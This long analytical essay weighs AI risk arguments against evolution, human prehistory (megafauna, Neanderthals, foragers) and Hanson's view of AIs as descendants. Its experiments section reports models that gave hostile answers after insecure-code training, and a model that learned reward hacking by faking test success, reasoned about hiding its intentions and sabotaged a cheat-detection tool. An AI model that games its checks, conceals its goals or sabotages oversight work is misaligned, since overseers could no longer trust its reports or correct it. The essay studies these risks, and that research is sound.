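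If progress is gradual, the ability to retest and retrain models gives people a large advantage over natural selection. This advantage is much smaller if a model learns to hide its goals before anyone has looked for them, or improves faster than people can test it.

### Whether human text produces human goals

Language models start with a vast record of what people care about, whereas natural selection had no values to copy. In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of the book, Collier thinks this difference counts against the prediction that AI will have alien goals. The book cites Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage. As Collier says, jealousy is hardly an alien motive, and later chatbots very rarely behave like that. She also notes that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected people to write an AI's goals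 by hand. Now that developers train AI on human writing instead, the book gives that training as the reason AI's goals will be strange.

Barnett and colleagues make the same point about the supplement's list of bad behaviour, which includes blackmail, cheating at coding tasks and antisemitic outbursts. People do all of these things. But a human motive isn't necessarily a safe one, and few people would trust a blackmailer with unlimited power. Human text gives developers good material to work with, but it also contains many examples of harmful motives and behaviour.

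The supplement also warns that a friendly chatbot is poor evidence of friendly goals, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say this of anybody. A colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. The comparison is only partly fair, because we trust the colleague based on how much we know about people who bake, while the two sides dispute what we should expect of an AI before seeing any evidence. But Barnett and colleagues are right to ask what observation would count against the theory.

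### Experiments on AI models

Researchers can now change how a model learns and observe what else changes. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked it about other subjects. On eight hand-picked questions, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. On a broader set of questions they had fixed in advance, the figure was about 6%. The original model gave almost no such answers.

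In a second version of the training data, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user explained that it was for a security class, and the hostility almost disappeared. The model had apparently learned something about what sort of assistant would write such code, as well as how to write it. This weakens the simple reassurance, because nobody had trained the model to be hostile. It also differs from natural selection, where changes in how squirrels bury nuts have never made them malicious.

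The effect was weaker in several other models, and a model that gives a hostile answer in a chat does not necessarily have a hostile plan. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a pattern of internal activity resembling a "toxic persona" largely controlled the behaviour, and that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour. This is the kind of inspection and repair that MacAskill had in mind.

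A second experiment is closer to how companies train models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic took a model that had learned from documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew it could cheat on. One way to cheat was to make a program exit early with a signal that the scoring system counted as success.

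The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about hiding bad intentions. When they asked it to help build a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in some longer tasks where it acted on its own. This result looks very much like the shallow patch Bensinger describes.

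The most surprising result came from a small change to the training instructions. When they told the model that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as much, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. As with the insecure code, the effect of training depended more on what the act meant than on the act itself. However, the researchers taught the model about the tricks and chose tasks where these would work, so the experiment shows that realistic training *can* produce this result but doesn't measure how often it does.

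A third study, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), tests whether the text a model learns from affects its goals. Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained small language models from scratch, with 6.9 billion internal numbers each, and varied the text about AI in their training data. Adding many documents about well-behaved AI cut the share of harmful choices from 45% to 9% on questions that offered a safe action and a harmful one. Adding documents about misbehaving AI raised it. Later training as an assistant weakened these differences but didn't erase them. Answering a question about an imaginary dilemma is very different from acting in a real one, and much larger models might respond differently. Still, developers evidently have some control over a model's starting values, while natural selection had no such control.

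### Whether the parallel is still useful

These experiments refute the simple reassurance that a system trained for a goal will always end up with that goal. A model trained to pass programming tests learned to cheat and to sabotage. This evidence comes from AI training itself, so it doesn't depend on whether natural selection resembles AI training.

These results are also some evidence against the warning. One sentence of instructions removed most of the harm, which would be unlikely if a model's goals were practically impossible to predict or influence. But the researchers found this remedy only after seeing the problem, so Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a company may not get a second attempt with a system powerful enough to resist correction.

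Some researchers think the parallel had little value even before such experiments. In *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, one participant lists things the parallel gets right. For instance, bacteria that evolve resistance to an antibiotic usually do worse than other bacteria when the antibiotic is absent, and models trained to resist attacks usually do somewhat worse at ordinary tasks. Another replies that anyone can find matches like these after the fact, and that a little knowledge of how AI training works makes the comparison unnecessary. The second participant thinks the brain is a better guide, because ideas about brains have helped people design AI, and knows of no case where ideas about evolution did.

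The parallel had one use, which was to make people doubt the reassurance before anyone could test it on a capable AI. Experiments can't test what a system would do once nobody could correct it, and the human case is least informative on that question because natural selection can still act on people. If wanting few children is partly inherited, people who want many will slowly become more common, and the drift will partly reverse. An AI that had escaped human control would face no such correction from its developers.

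## What happened to those already there when humans and farmers arrived

If an AI escaped correction, much would depend on how it treated people. People who warn about loss of control predict that a more capable kind of agent, with its own aims, will take control of the future from those who were there first. A parody can refute that argument only with an earlier case where the first occupants did well, so testing the parody requires checking what happened to them.

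*What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, by the legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez, includes a parody in which scholarly bees in 10,000 BC write papers warning that humans will soon reshape the world, perhaps with catastrophic results for bees. He thinks the bees would be giving the risk too much weight, because humans need pollinators and now have good reason to look after them.

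But the arguments in those papers would have been right if applied to mammoths when humans arrived. The bees refute the claim that a capable newcomer *always* ruins those already there. To test a weaker claim, we need to know how often this happens. The origin of life can't help here, because nothing on the lifeless Earth had aims or controlled anything, so none of the argument's premises were true.

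### The largest animals

Elephants, rhinos, hippos and giraffes are most of what remains of a much larger group of giant plant-eaters. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 land species that weighed a tonne or more, 11 of which were still alive in AD 1000. Australia lost every land species over 50 kilograms. Few species of small animals, plants or sea life died out in the same period.

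The review attributes most of the losses of big animals to people and little or none to climate. The losses came at different times in different places, and where no earlier kind of human had lived, the well-dated losses came around or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. They fell mainly between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago in Australia, began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago in the Americas, and reached New Zealand only about 600 years ago. Earlier climate swings had been just as violent without killing off big animals in particular. Elephants and their relatives, for example, had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million.

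*Destructive by nature?* (Cardini, 2025) notes that scientists still debate whether small bands of hunters could have caused the extinctions, and *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* (2026) calls the evidence from South America inconclusive. Australia is the hardest case. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* (2016) analysed 659 fossil ages and rejected climate as the main cause, but put the disappearance about 13,500 years after people arrived. Archaeologists have found no kill sites there. Researchers had read one cut bone as a sign of butchery, but it was probably already dry or fossilised when someone cut it, according to *Australia's First Peoples* (2025).

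Hunters could still have wiped out a species they lived alongside for a long time, even without meaning to, because large animals breed slowly. Suppose births exceed natural deaths by 3% a year and hunters kill 4% a year. The population then shrinks by 1% a year. Over thirty years it falls by about a quarter, which a hunter might not notice, but at that rate a population of 10,000 is down to its last animal in roughly nine centuries.

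That last feature makes the case relevant to AI, since many people warn that AI could ruin humanity as a side effect of pursuing something else. If Svenning and colleagues are right about the cause, the warning passes this test. One large difference is that mammoths had no say in what humans became, while people build AI systems and can choose when to deploy them.

### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals were much more like us than mammoths were. They lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago, and they vanished as modern humans spread into their range. Experts don't agree that modern humans were the main cause, although the timing suggests it.

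*An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* (Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt, 2021) reports a survey in which 216 researchers rated possible causes of the Neanderthals' disappearance from 0 to 6. Demographic causes averaged 3.41, environmental ones 3.08 and competition with modern humans 2.40. Small population size scored highest of any single factor, at 4.44. Fewer than a third of the experts invited by email replied, and opinions about competition varied widely, so the ranking is only a rough guide to what researchers in the field believe.

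In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) used models to argue that the Neanderthals' small numbers might have been enough to cause their extinction. (An Allee effect is a fall in growth when a population is so sparse that its members struggle to find mates.) In these models, Neanderthals could die out even if they were as clever as modern humans and never competed with them.

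Newer DNA evidence makes a slow genetic decline among late Neanderthals look unlikely. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, recovered genetic data from 27 individuals at ten sites in Belgium and France. Harmful mutations had not built up over time, and the best-preserved genome showed no sign of recent inbreeding. Bad luck and a shortage of mates remain possible explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance.

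Another idea is that modern humans absorbed the Neanderthals. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, calculate that if small groups of modern humans kept joining Neanderthal bands, almost all the Neanderthal DNA would be gone within 10,000 to 30,000 years. Modern humans would have needed no advantage other than being far more numerous.

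The Belgian and French data fit this model poorly. Researchers now have nuclear DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived less than 50,000 years ago, and none of them had a recent modern human ancestor. If newcomers had been joining Neanderthal bands for millennia, some of the 16 should have had such an ancestor. By contrast, all 13 known genomes of modern humans who lived in Eurasia more than 40,000 years ago contain Neanderthal DNA. Perhaps the children of mixed couples usually grew up among modern humans.

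Whatever the cause, Neanderthals are extinct and no longer control anything, so a critic of the warning can't use them as a counterexample. They also give its defenders little support. If Neanderthals died out because of their small numbers alone, the mechanism in the warning, a more capable newcomer, played no part.

### Foragers who met farmers

When farming spread across Europe, both the foragers and the arriving farmers were *Homo sapiens*, and geneticists can work out whose descendants remained. In *Ancient genomes indicate population replacement in Early Neolithic Britain*, Brace, Diekmann and colleagues (2019) compared the genomes of 6 foragers and 67 early farmers. The farmers were descended mostly from continental migrants and only slightly from local foragers. In *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*, Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues (2024)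 found much the same abrupt change.

Later arrivals largely replaced the farmers too. In Denmark, people with ancestry from the eastern steppe replaced them about a thousand years later. *The Beaker phenomenon and the genomic transformation of northwest Europe* (Olalde, Brace and colleagues, 2018), which draws on 400 ancient Europeans, reports that newcomers who brought Bell Beaker pottery to Britain accounted for about 90% of the gene pool there within a few centuries of arriving.

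These figures measure ancestry, so they don't show how much violence there was. If ten farmers arrive for every forager and everyone marries regardless of origin, forager ancestry drops to 9% even if nobody is killed. Disease or massacre could produce the same number. The cause matters less to the test than it might seem, because in every case the foragers' way of life ended and other people's descendants decided what came next.

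In central Anatolia, the outcome was different. In *Late Pleistocene human genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers of central Anatolia* (2019), Feldman, Fernández-Domínguez and colleagues compared a forager who lived there 15,000 years ago with early farmers from the region, and estimated that 80–90% of the farmers' ancestry was local. The sample includes only one forager, but it suggests that the people already there took up farming themselves. The warning was false for them because they could adopt the new way of living. Anyone who expects people to stay in charge by adopting AI is assuming that AI, like wheat, will have no plans of its own.

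Foragers who became farmers may still have suffered worse health. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans, estimated from their skeletons, with the heights their DNA predicted. Early farmers were on average 3.8 centimetres shorter than expected, relative to the foragers before them. Adjusting for ancestry reduced the gap to 2.8 centimetres, which could be due to chance. Cohen and Armelagos's collection of studies, *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), found worsening health in 19 of 21 societies that took up farming.

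Skeletons can be misleading evidence of a people's health. A sick child who dies quickly leaves unmarked bones, while one who survives for years may have bones that show the illness. A cemetery with many damaged bones might therefore belong to people who were better at surviving disease. Wood, Milner and colleagues raised this problem in *The Osteological Paradox* (1992). A shortfall in height is less open to this objection than bone damage, although it still comes only from people who lived to be adults.

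### What made coexistence last

Brennan-Marquez's main claim is that creatures with conflicting aims rarely ruin one another. He gives the example of Ethiopian wolves, which wander among gelada monkeys and leave the monkeys' young alone. Zoologists think the monkeys' presence helps the wolves catch rodents, while the wolves may keep other predators away. Swimmers usually find it easier to go round jellyfish than to kill them, and most people never think about plankton. Criminal gangs and rival companies seldom fight to the death, because a desperate opponent can do a lot of damage and new markets cost less than a war.

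These arrangements last because one side supplies something the other would find hard to replace, can seriously harm an attacker, or isn't in the way. Giant ground sloths had none of these protections. They were worth more to hunters dead than alive, they couldn't fight back well against spears, and they lived on land that people wanted to use. Whether people would be safe alongside a misaligned AI depends on whether they had any of these protections. We can't learn that by counting peaceful species, because most of them, including plankton, were never in serious conflict with us.

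He also argues more generally that greater ability makes avoidance and cooperation easier, as well as killing, so he sees no reason for the mix of outcomes to get worse as the stronger side gets stronger. The history of hunting is a fair test of this, and there more ability did make the mix worse. Earlier kinds of human were also capable hunters of big game, but Svenning and colleagues report that only the spread of *Homo sapiens* brought severe extinctions across most of the world.

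Europe's wolf population has grown by more than 1,800% since the early 1960s and its beaver population by more than 16,000%, although Europeans are far better armed than any Stone Age hunter. These populations recovered because people became more willing to tolerate wild animals. This supports Brennan-Marquez's view that ability alone doesn't settle the outcome. It also shows how little influence the wolves have over the outcome, since the recovery has already led to calls to control the numbers of large predators.

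The aurochs, the ancestor of cattle, is extinct in the wild, but more than a billion of its domesticated descendants are alive today. Brennan-Marquez suggests that domestication by an AI needn't be a catastrophe and might even let people flourish. That may be right, but cattle don't decide where they live or when they die. If people ended up in a similar position, the prediction that humans will lose control would be correct even though the prediction of extinction was wrong.

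Africa and southern Asia kept more of their large animals than other regions did. One explanation is that hunters there improved slowly enough for the animals to adapt. If so, this gives some support to the view that a slow AI takeoff would be safer than a fast one. But nobody has shown what the adaptation was. The most vulnerable species may instead have died out earlier, as the largest tortoises did in Africa, leaving only the hardier ones.

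### "We came through every earlier transition"

People sometimes try to reassure others about AI by saying that we have been through upheavals before and are still here. Taken at face value, a record of four transitions with no failures still leaves a one-in-six chance of disaster next time, according to a rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If you start by assuming that every failure rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and then see *n* trials with *f* failures, the chance that the next trial fails is (*f* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), which here is 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%.

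That number is much shakier than it looks, because it depends on what counts as a trial and on who "we" are.

| Past trials | Survived | Failed | Estimated chance of failure next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First life, humans, farming and industry | 4 | 0 | 17% |
| The biologists' eight transitions, plus farming and industry | 10 | 0 | 8% |
| Transitions that modern humans lived through (farming and industry) | 2 | 0 | 25% |
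| Arrivals of something more capable than modern humans | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Giant plant-eaters during the spread of humans | 11 | 46 | 80% |

Only farming and industry can count as transitions that humans survived, because nobody existed before the origin of life and we were the newcomers when humans appeared. Even these two count as survivals only for humanity as a whole, because many forager peoples left few descendants. The 50% in the fourth row is Laplace's starting assumption, since that row has no trials. The last row has many trials, but all 57 species faced the same newcomer, so they aren't 57 independent tests.

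Laplace's rule refutes one version of the reassurance, that four cases without a disaster make the risk negligible. But it can't provide a risk estimate for AI, because a different starting assumption would change the answer a good deal, and there is no special reason to prefer Laplace's assumption that all failure rates are equally likely.

### What survivors can't see

Another reason to distrust a clean record is that if humanity had failed to survive one of these transitions, nobody would be left to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call this gap in the evidence an "anthropic shadow", in a paper of that name about asteroids, volcanoes and other threats to humanity.

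If a great catastrophe struck 50 of 100 inhabited planets and only a tenth of those still had anyone on them afterwards, observers would remain on 5 stricken planets and 50 untouched ones. Only 5 of these 55 planets would have a catastrophe in their past, so the observers would put the rate at about 9%, when the true rate is 50%. If the catastrophe always killed everyone, none of the remaining observers would find one in their planet's past.

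In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas agrees that we could never discover such a disaster in our own past, but he denies that this makes the historical record misleading or biases our estimates. The philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad shows why someone might agree with him. A prisoner who hears fifty rifles go off and finds himself alive has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. His survival is evidence even though he could never have observed his own death.

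The disagreement greatly changes the estimated risk. Suppose you think the risk that a transition wipes out those who face it is the same for every transition, and equally likely to be 50% or 1%. A species has about a 6% chance of surviving four transitions at the higher risk and a 96% chance at the lower. If survival counts as evidence, your belief in the higher risk falls from 50% to about 6% after four transitions, and the risk from a fifth is about 4%. If survival is not evidence, because only survivors can ask the question, the risk from a fifth stays at about 25%.

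We can avoid much of this problem by looking at what happened to others. Most of the giant plant-eaters died out, but we could still be here if all 57 species had survived. The same is true of the foragers of Britain and Denmark. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) conclude from our species' 200,000 years of survival that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. They make a similar check by comparing this with how long other mammals and other kinds of human have lasted. They add that the result doesn't guarantee our safety from dangers our ancestors never faced.

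Some bias remains. We could never have found that Neanderthals drove out modern humans, because we wouldn't be here to study them. Large animals with sturdy bones are also more likely to be preserved as fossils. But neither bias could make it look as if most giant animals had died out when most had survived.

### Which past cases count

All these numbers depend on a disputed choice of reference class, the set of past cases considered similar enough to AI to supply a base rate. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor group AI with electricity, the car and the internet in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", as Thompson (2026) recounts in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. None of those inventions ever took control from its users, but none had goals or could make plans, so their good record is weak evidence about a machine that has goals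 and can plan.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the comparison because it expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, which no earlier technology did on its own. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, uses three classes: nuclear technology for the risks, the Industrial Revolution for the effect on work, and fifty years of computing for the continuity. These are sensible as description, but their outcomes differed too much to give a single base rate.

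David Manheim (2026), in *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI is a normal technology but denies that this is comforting. He argues that farming and industry harmed most of the people who lived through their arrival, even though their descendants gained. By his count, the bad period lasted about 10,000 years for farming and closer to 100 for industry. If AI's bad period were shorter by the same factor, it would last about a year, and he worries about how bad that year could be. He offers two-to-one odds that even if things turn out fairly well by 2040, people will widely agree that AI did more harm than good for a while.

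Manheim says he had farming and industry in mind before he started and got the rest of his list by asking ChatGPT for the five largest technological changes. When its first account of their effects left out the harms, he asked again with a question he admits was leading. He also names exceptions that helped people from the start, such as vaccines and sanitation. One reader doubted that all the misery of early industry was new, because deaths had outnumbered births in big cities since Roman times and child labour was already normal. The skeletons support Manheim's claim about farming better than his own examples do, though the drop in height is modest and uncertain.

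He concedes that the exercise may use the wrong reference class, since AI might resemble a new and smarter species more than a new tool. The relevant precedent would then be the extinction of the mammoths, not the two or three cases that ended mostly well. Each side can pick the class that supports its view and then accuse the other of ignoring history.

Yudkowsky complained about this in a 2010 post called *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*. Taking the outside view means estimating something from similar past cases. He accepted this for routine jobs, as he did in his debate with Hanson, but objected to people who name a class of cases, announce its base rate and treat any further discussion of causes as a mistake. He was replying to someone who had grouped belief in a coming superintelligence with every other belief in a coming new world, none of which had come true.

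Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2024 with *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, a parable about an investment firm that has paid 144% to everyone who withdrew their money after two years. The firm's spokesperson says that a true empiricist must expect the next investors to get the same, and that talk of fraud is only theory. But a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money, would produce the same record. He thinks people make the spokesperson's mistake when they infer from the good behaviour of today's AI that much smarter systems will behave well too. He argues that a system with different goals that understood its position would also behave well until it could win.

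The parable slightly understates the value of track records. Suppose one in ten such firms is a fraud, and a fraud has a 20% chance of collapsing each year. After five good years, the chance that the firm is a fraud has fallen from 10% to 3.5%. But the record is no evidence of honesty if frauds collapse only once they reach a size this firm hasn't reached. The dispute about AI is over which of these situations we are in. A longer run of good years can't settle that, so an investor would do better to ask for the accounts.

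In the same piece, Yudkowsky gives two conditions for relying on the outside view. There should be only one defensible reference class, and the new case should be as similar to the old ones as they are to each other. A routine job like this year's Christmas shopping easily meets both. AI fails the first condition, as Manheim's doubts about his own reference class show, and it probably fails the second. That rules out both using "we came through every earlier transition" as a base rate and telling people they have an 80% chance of dying out as the giant sloths did.

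## Replacing "AI" with "descendants"

Two people can agree on how often newcomers displaced those already there and still disagree about whether that was bad. Hanson bases an objection to AI warnings on this kind of disagreement. He thinks people who fear AI are afraid of being succeeded by something more capable that wants different things, which every older generation has faced.

### Hanson's substitution

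In 2012 Hanson replied to a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who had warned that machines might become so much better than people at science, manufacturing and strategy that people would have nothing to bargain with. They argued that unless someone programmed an AI to preserve what humans value, it might destroy those things, and humans too, as a side effect.

Hanson's reply, which the post *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"* reprints in full, quotes this warning with "descendants" in place of "machines" and "AI". It still makes sense. A monk in medieval England could have feared that more powerful people with different values would one day destroy the monasteries, and Henry VIII's government did. Hanson's argument goes roughly like this:

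1. Human capacity has grown, and its growth has sped up, mainly in the big transitions to humans, farming and industry.
2. People's values have changed too, and faster when capacity changed faster.
3. Lifespans have stayed the same or lengthened, so each person now lives through more change.
4. Older people therefore share the world with younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike, and faster change makes this conflict worse.
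5. The warning about AI concerns powerful successors with different values. It matters little whether they are machines or flesh.
6. So AI would bring a sharper form of an old conflict, not a new kind of danger.
7. Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. Guaranteeing the values of AI would take far more control than that, and we should be wary of anyone who seeks it.

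The growth figures suggest how much sharper the conflict could get. At Hanson's rates, the economy grew by less than 0.02% over sixty years in the hunting era and by about 5% in the farming era. An economy that doubles every fifteen years grows sixteenfold in sixty years.

Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted AI with a transparent design and a clearly defined goal, and they wanted progress to slow down until someone knew how to build it. Hanson calls people who want this "value totalitarians", because they would give up growth to control values, as political totalitarians give it up to control society. He points out that either every team building AI would have to choose good values, or the first to succeed would have to stop all the others. He doubts this could work and fears the concentration of power it would require, though he admits the idea deserves to be considered.

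His worry about power doesn't depend on the comparison with children. A project that could halt all its rivals would be dangerous whatever AI turned out to be like. The comparison matters for the fifth step, which most of the replies attack.

### Whether AI resembles a new generation

Whoever posted Hanson's text gave one reply on behalf of Muehlhauser and Salamon, though without expecting them to put it the same way. Calling a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our "child" would give us no reason to treat it as we treat children. Someone who wants us to treat AI like a new generation has to show that it resembles one in the respects that matter. Developers may also be able to choose how close the resemblance is, for example by building systems that have no feelings. If they can, they need a reason to choose the more childlike kind.

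The same reply rejects the charge of brainwashing. If one method of building AI would make it friendly to humans and another would make it unfriendly, choosing either decides what the AI will value. Choosing the easier method, or not looking at what it produces, doesn't leave the AI any freer.

A reader of the post objected that values can differ far more between humans and AI than between human generations. People have disagreed with their grandparents about which god to worship and which enemies they may kill, but no generation has wanted to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware. Every human generation has much the same biology, which limits how far culture can move its values. AI has no such biology, although training on human writing may partly limit its values too. Hanson's second step concerns how *fast* values change, which doesn't determine how far they could go.

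Another reader noted that younger people have seldom been both able and willing to exterminate their elders, and suggested that value totalitarianism would be much more popular if they had been. Most grown children could overpower their elderly parents, who are safe because hardly any child wants to. Upbringing has been only modestly successful, but that has been good enough because children who turn out badly usually disappoint their parents rather than kill them. If Hanson thinks the same will be true of AI, he is predicting what AI will value, and the history of human families can't confirm that prediction.

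His comparison works much better for the software copies of human brains that he expects. Such a copy would start with a particular person's values, so nobody would have to work out how to give it human values. A third reader thought Hanson's criticism would be reasonable if aimed at people who want to control those copies, but that other kinds of AI don't start with a person's values.

### Whether AIs are literally our descendants

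Hanson has since made the claim stronger. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay in the magazine Quillette, he argues that future AIs are "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" for whatever parts of us shape our own and our descendants' behaviour, and says that for at least ten thousand years these have been mostly cultural. He says we are now giving AIs our tendencies towards love, laughter, law and inquiry, which they will pass on to the AIs they build. Evolution made us suspicious of strange rivals, but Hanson thinks directing that suspicion at our own descendants is an evolutionary mistake.

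Hanson compares AI to people who might leave Earth. Someone could argue that nobody should ever leave, because space is so large that its inhabitants will eventually dominate. Hanson thinks this is confused, because until people live in space, future space dwellers are only one set of our possible descendants and not a rival group. He allows an exception for those who expect their own descendants to be badly suited to space. With AI, that exception covers nearly everyone who has children, because a child could move to space but can't become an AI unless somebody invents a way to copy brains.

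*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on the blog *On Memetics*, objects that Hanson confuses genes with memes, the ideas and habits people copy from one another. AIs inherit our memes but not our DNA, so the conflict is between two lines of inheritance. A person can belong to both lines and still care much more about one.

In a later post, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson replies that "descendant" is a technical term in the general theory of natural selection, covering any similar thing that an earlier thing causes. He accepts odd consequences, such as that if you kick a pebble and it knocks others in the same direction, those are your descendants, though not valuable ones, because they share few features with you and soon stop. A nuclear explosion is a longer cascade that also ends. A computer virus that can change as it copies itself could last longer than one that can't,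 so Hanson considers it a potentially more valuable descendant.

This deals with the objection about weapons by accepting that weapons are descendants, but it makes the moral claim harder to believe. Most people would be more frightened of the virus that can change, with good reason. Hanson does give a fuller account, in which the descendants that most deserve our support are those that inherit more of our features, need our help more, do less harm to our other descendants and are more likely to spread widely. An AI that wiped out humanity would do about as badly as possible on the third of these standards. One of his readers also pointed out that people care about particular human beings and about traits they share with them, and seldom about descendants as such. Calling AIs descendants therefore doesn't make people care about them. Appealing to natural selection, which favours indulging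 one's descendants, doesn't help either, because people who use contraception already ignore what it favours.

His latest version, *AI is Acceleration* (2026), relies more on the historical trend. Descendants have consistently become able to win most conflicts with their living ancestors, and have adopted new values even when their ancestors disapproved. Ancestors have still made great sacrifices to help them prosper. He expects AIs to continue the pattern, and says preventing it would take "unprecedented powers" over descendants. His forecast is close to what Muehlhauser and Salamon feared.

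### Whether to want less control or more

Woods and Hudak's principle that parallel arguments stand or fall together leaves open whether to accept both or reject both. Hanson wants people who accept change in their children to accept it in AI too. In his 2024 essay *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith supposes for the sake of argument that Hanson is right about humans, and that even without AI our successors' values would drift until their world was worthless to us. Someone who cares about the future would then have a reason to seek more influence over human successors.

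Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to make us more like them. Carlsmith answers that our gladness is a poor test, because almost anyone is glad that whatever produced them didn't produce someone with different values. If we carelessly created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad that we hadn't interfered with their values. Approval that any successors would give is uninformative, as is a failure that a critic was certain to find.

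Carlsmith would ask instead whether the Greeks would be glad after reflection. Aristotle defended slavery, but if we could have convinced him that he was wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily use this defence, because he thinks competition and chance have changed values far more than reasoning has. On his account, we might horrify the Greeks even after they had thought it through. Following their example would then mean accepting successors who would horrify us even after reflection, and it is hard to see why anyone should agree to that.

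Carlsmith suspects Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be. He also remains uncomfortable with controlling what future people value, and thinks those who work on AI should take that discomfort seriously. He distinguishes controlling successors from choosing which ones to create. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. If you divert it to a button that will create Bill, who has a strict sense of duty, you haven't brainwashed Sally.

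Hanson suggested a milder kind of influence in *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), his reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Older generations could save for retirement and pay younger ones to preserve the loyalties that older people care about. The young would keep these contracts because breaking them would threaten the legal system everyone depends on. This works with human heirs, who need money and courts. It would work with AIs only if people had something to offer them and the AIs needed the same courts. Both conditions depend on the AIs' abilities and values, which the contracts were supposed to make less worrying.

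### An essay that accepts what happened to the foragers

The 2026 essay *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* applies the substitution to farming and accepts the result. People who want to pause AI often say they support technology in general but make an exception for AI because it threatens human survival. The essay argues that major technologies have always destroyed what people thought of as the world. Foragers saw their own way of life as everything that mattered, and farming would have looked like the end of it. The essay says that "in an important sense, they were right", since war, slavery and population replacement made whole forager cultures extinct.

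A forager who gave this warning would therefore have been right in many places, so the essay can't use farming to show that the warning about AI is false. It argues instead that the loss looks different from a wider point of view. Humanity was larger than those cultures and continued after they ended, and the world is larger than humanity in the same way. Most future friendships, discoveries and acts of kindness will probably take place among digital people, so caring only about the human species may one day seem as narrow as caring only about one tribe.

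The essay's author expects people and AIs to live together peacefully, and says it would be a terrible tragedy if AIs turned violent. But the author is happy to risk losing the familiar world in exchange for prosperity, and is glad that earlier generations took the same risk.

### Being glad about the past and choosing the future

Being glad that something happened doesn't commit anyone to wanting it to happen again. Someone whose parents met as refugees may be glad to exist and still think the war should have been prevented. The author's gladness about farming also reflects only one side, since many of the displaced foragers have no descendants to give their opinion.

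A defender of the essay can leave gladness out and ask whether an impartial outsider, 12,000 years ago, should have chosen a few million foragers forever or everything that followed farming, including plague and slavery but also medicine, literature and billions of lives. Anyone who answers farming accepts that enough good for later people can outweigh the end of a people's world. Ruling out the same exchange now just because we might be the ones who lose looks like favouritism.

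This is a good argument against anyone who says that no benefit could ever justify replacing humanity. But the outsider knows how farming turned out, and we don't know how AI will. Someone can approve of the result of a gamble without approving of the decision to take it.

Even if the gamble is worth taking, it may be better to wait. Suppose a good outcome from AI would be worth 10, a bad one would be worth nothing, and the chance of a good one is 60%. The gamble is then worth 6 on average. If thirty years of further work raised the chance to 90%, the gamble would be worth 9, so waiting would be better unless the delay itself reduced the value of a good outcome by more than a third. Thirty years is a tiny part of a future that lasts for millennia. A delay matters less the wider the point of view, so it is hard to use the wide view to oppose a pause.

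The essay objects that stopping AI would be like pausing electricity in 1880, because AI will eventually drive most technological progress. One reader replied that even if AI's basic intelligence stopped improving in 2027, growth would still rise comfortably above 5% a year as people put existing systems to use in robots and elsewhere. The author was very skeptical of this. Delay would most clearly harm people who would die before the benefits arrived. Barnett (2026) raises this concern in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, and justifies faster AI largely by the better medicine and greater prosperity it could bring to billions of people alive today. His reason is much easier to share than the essay's, but it depends on those people surviving.

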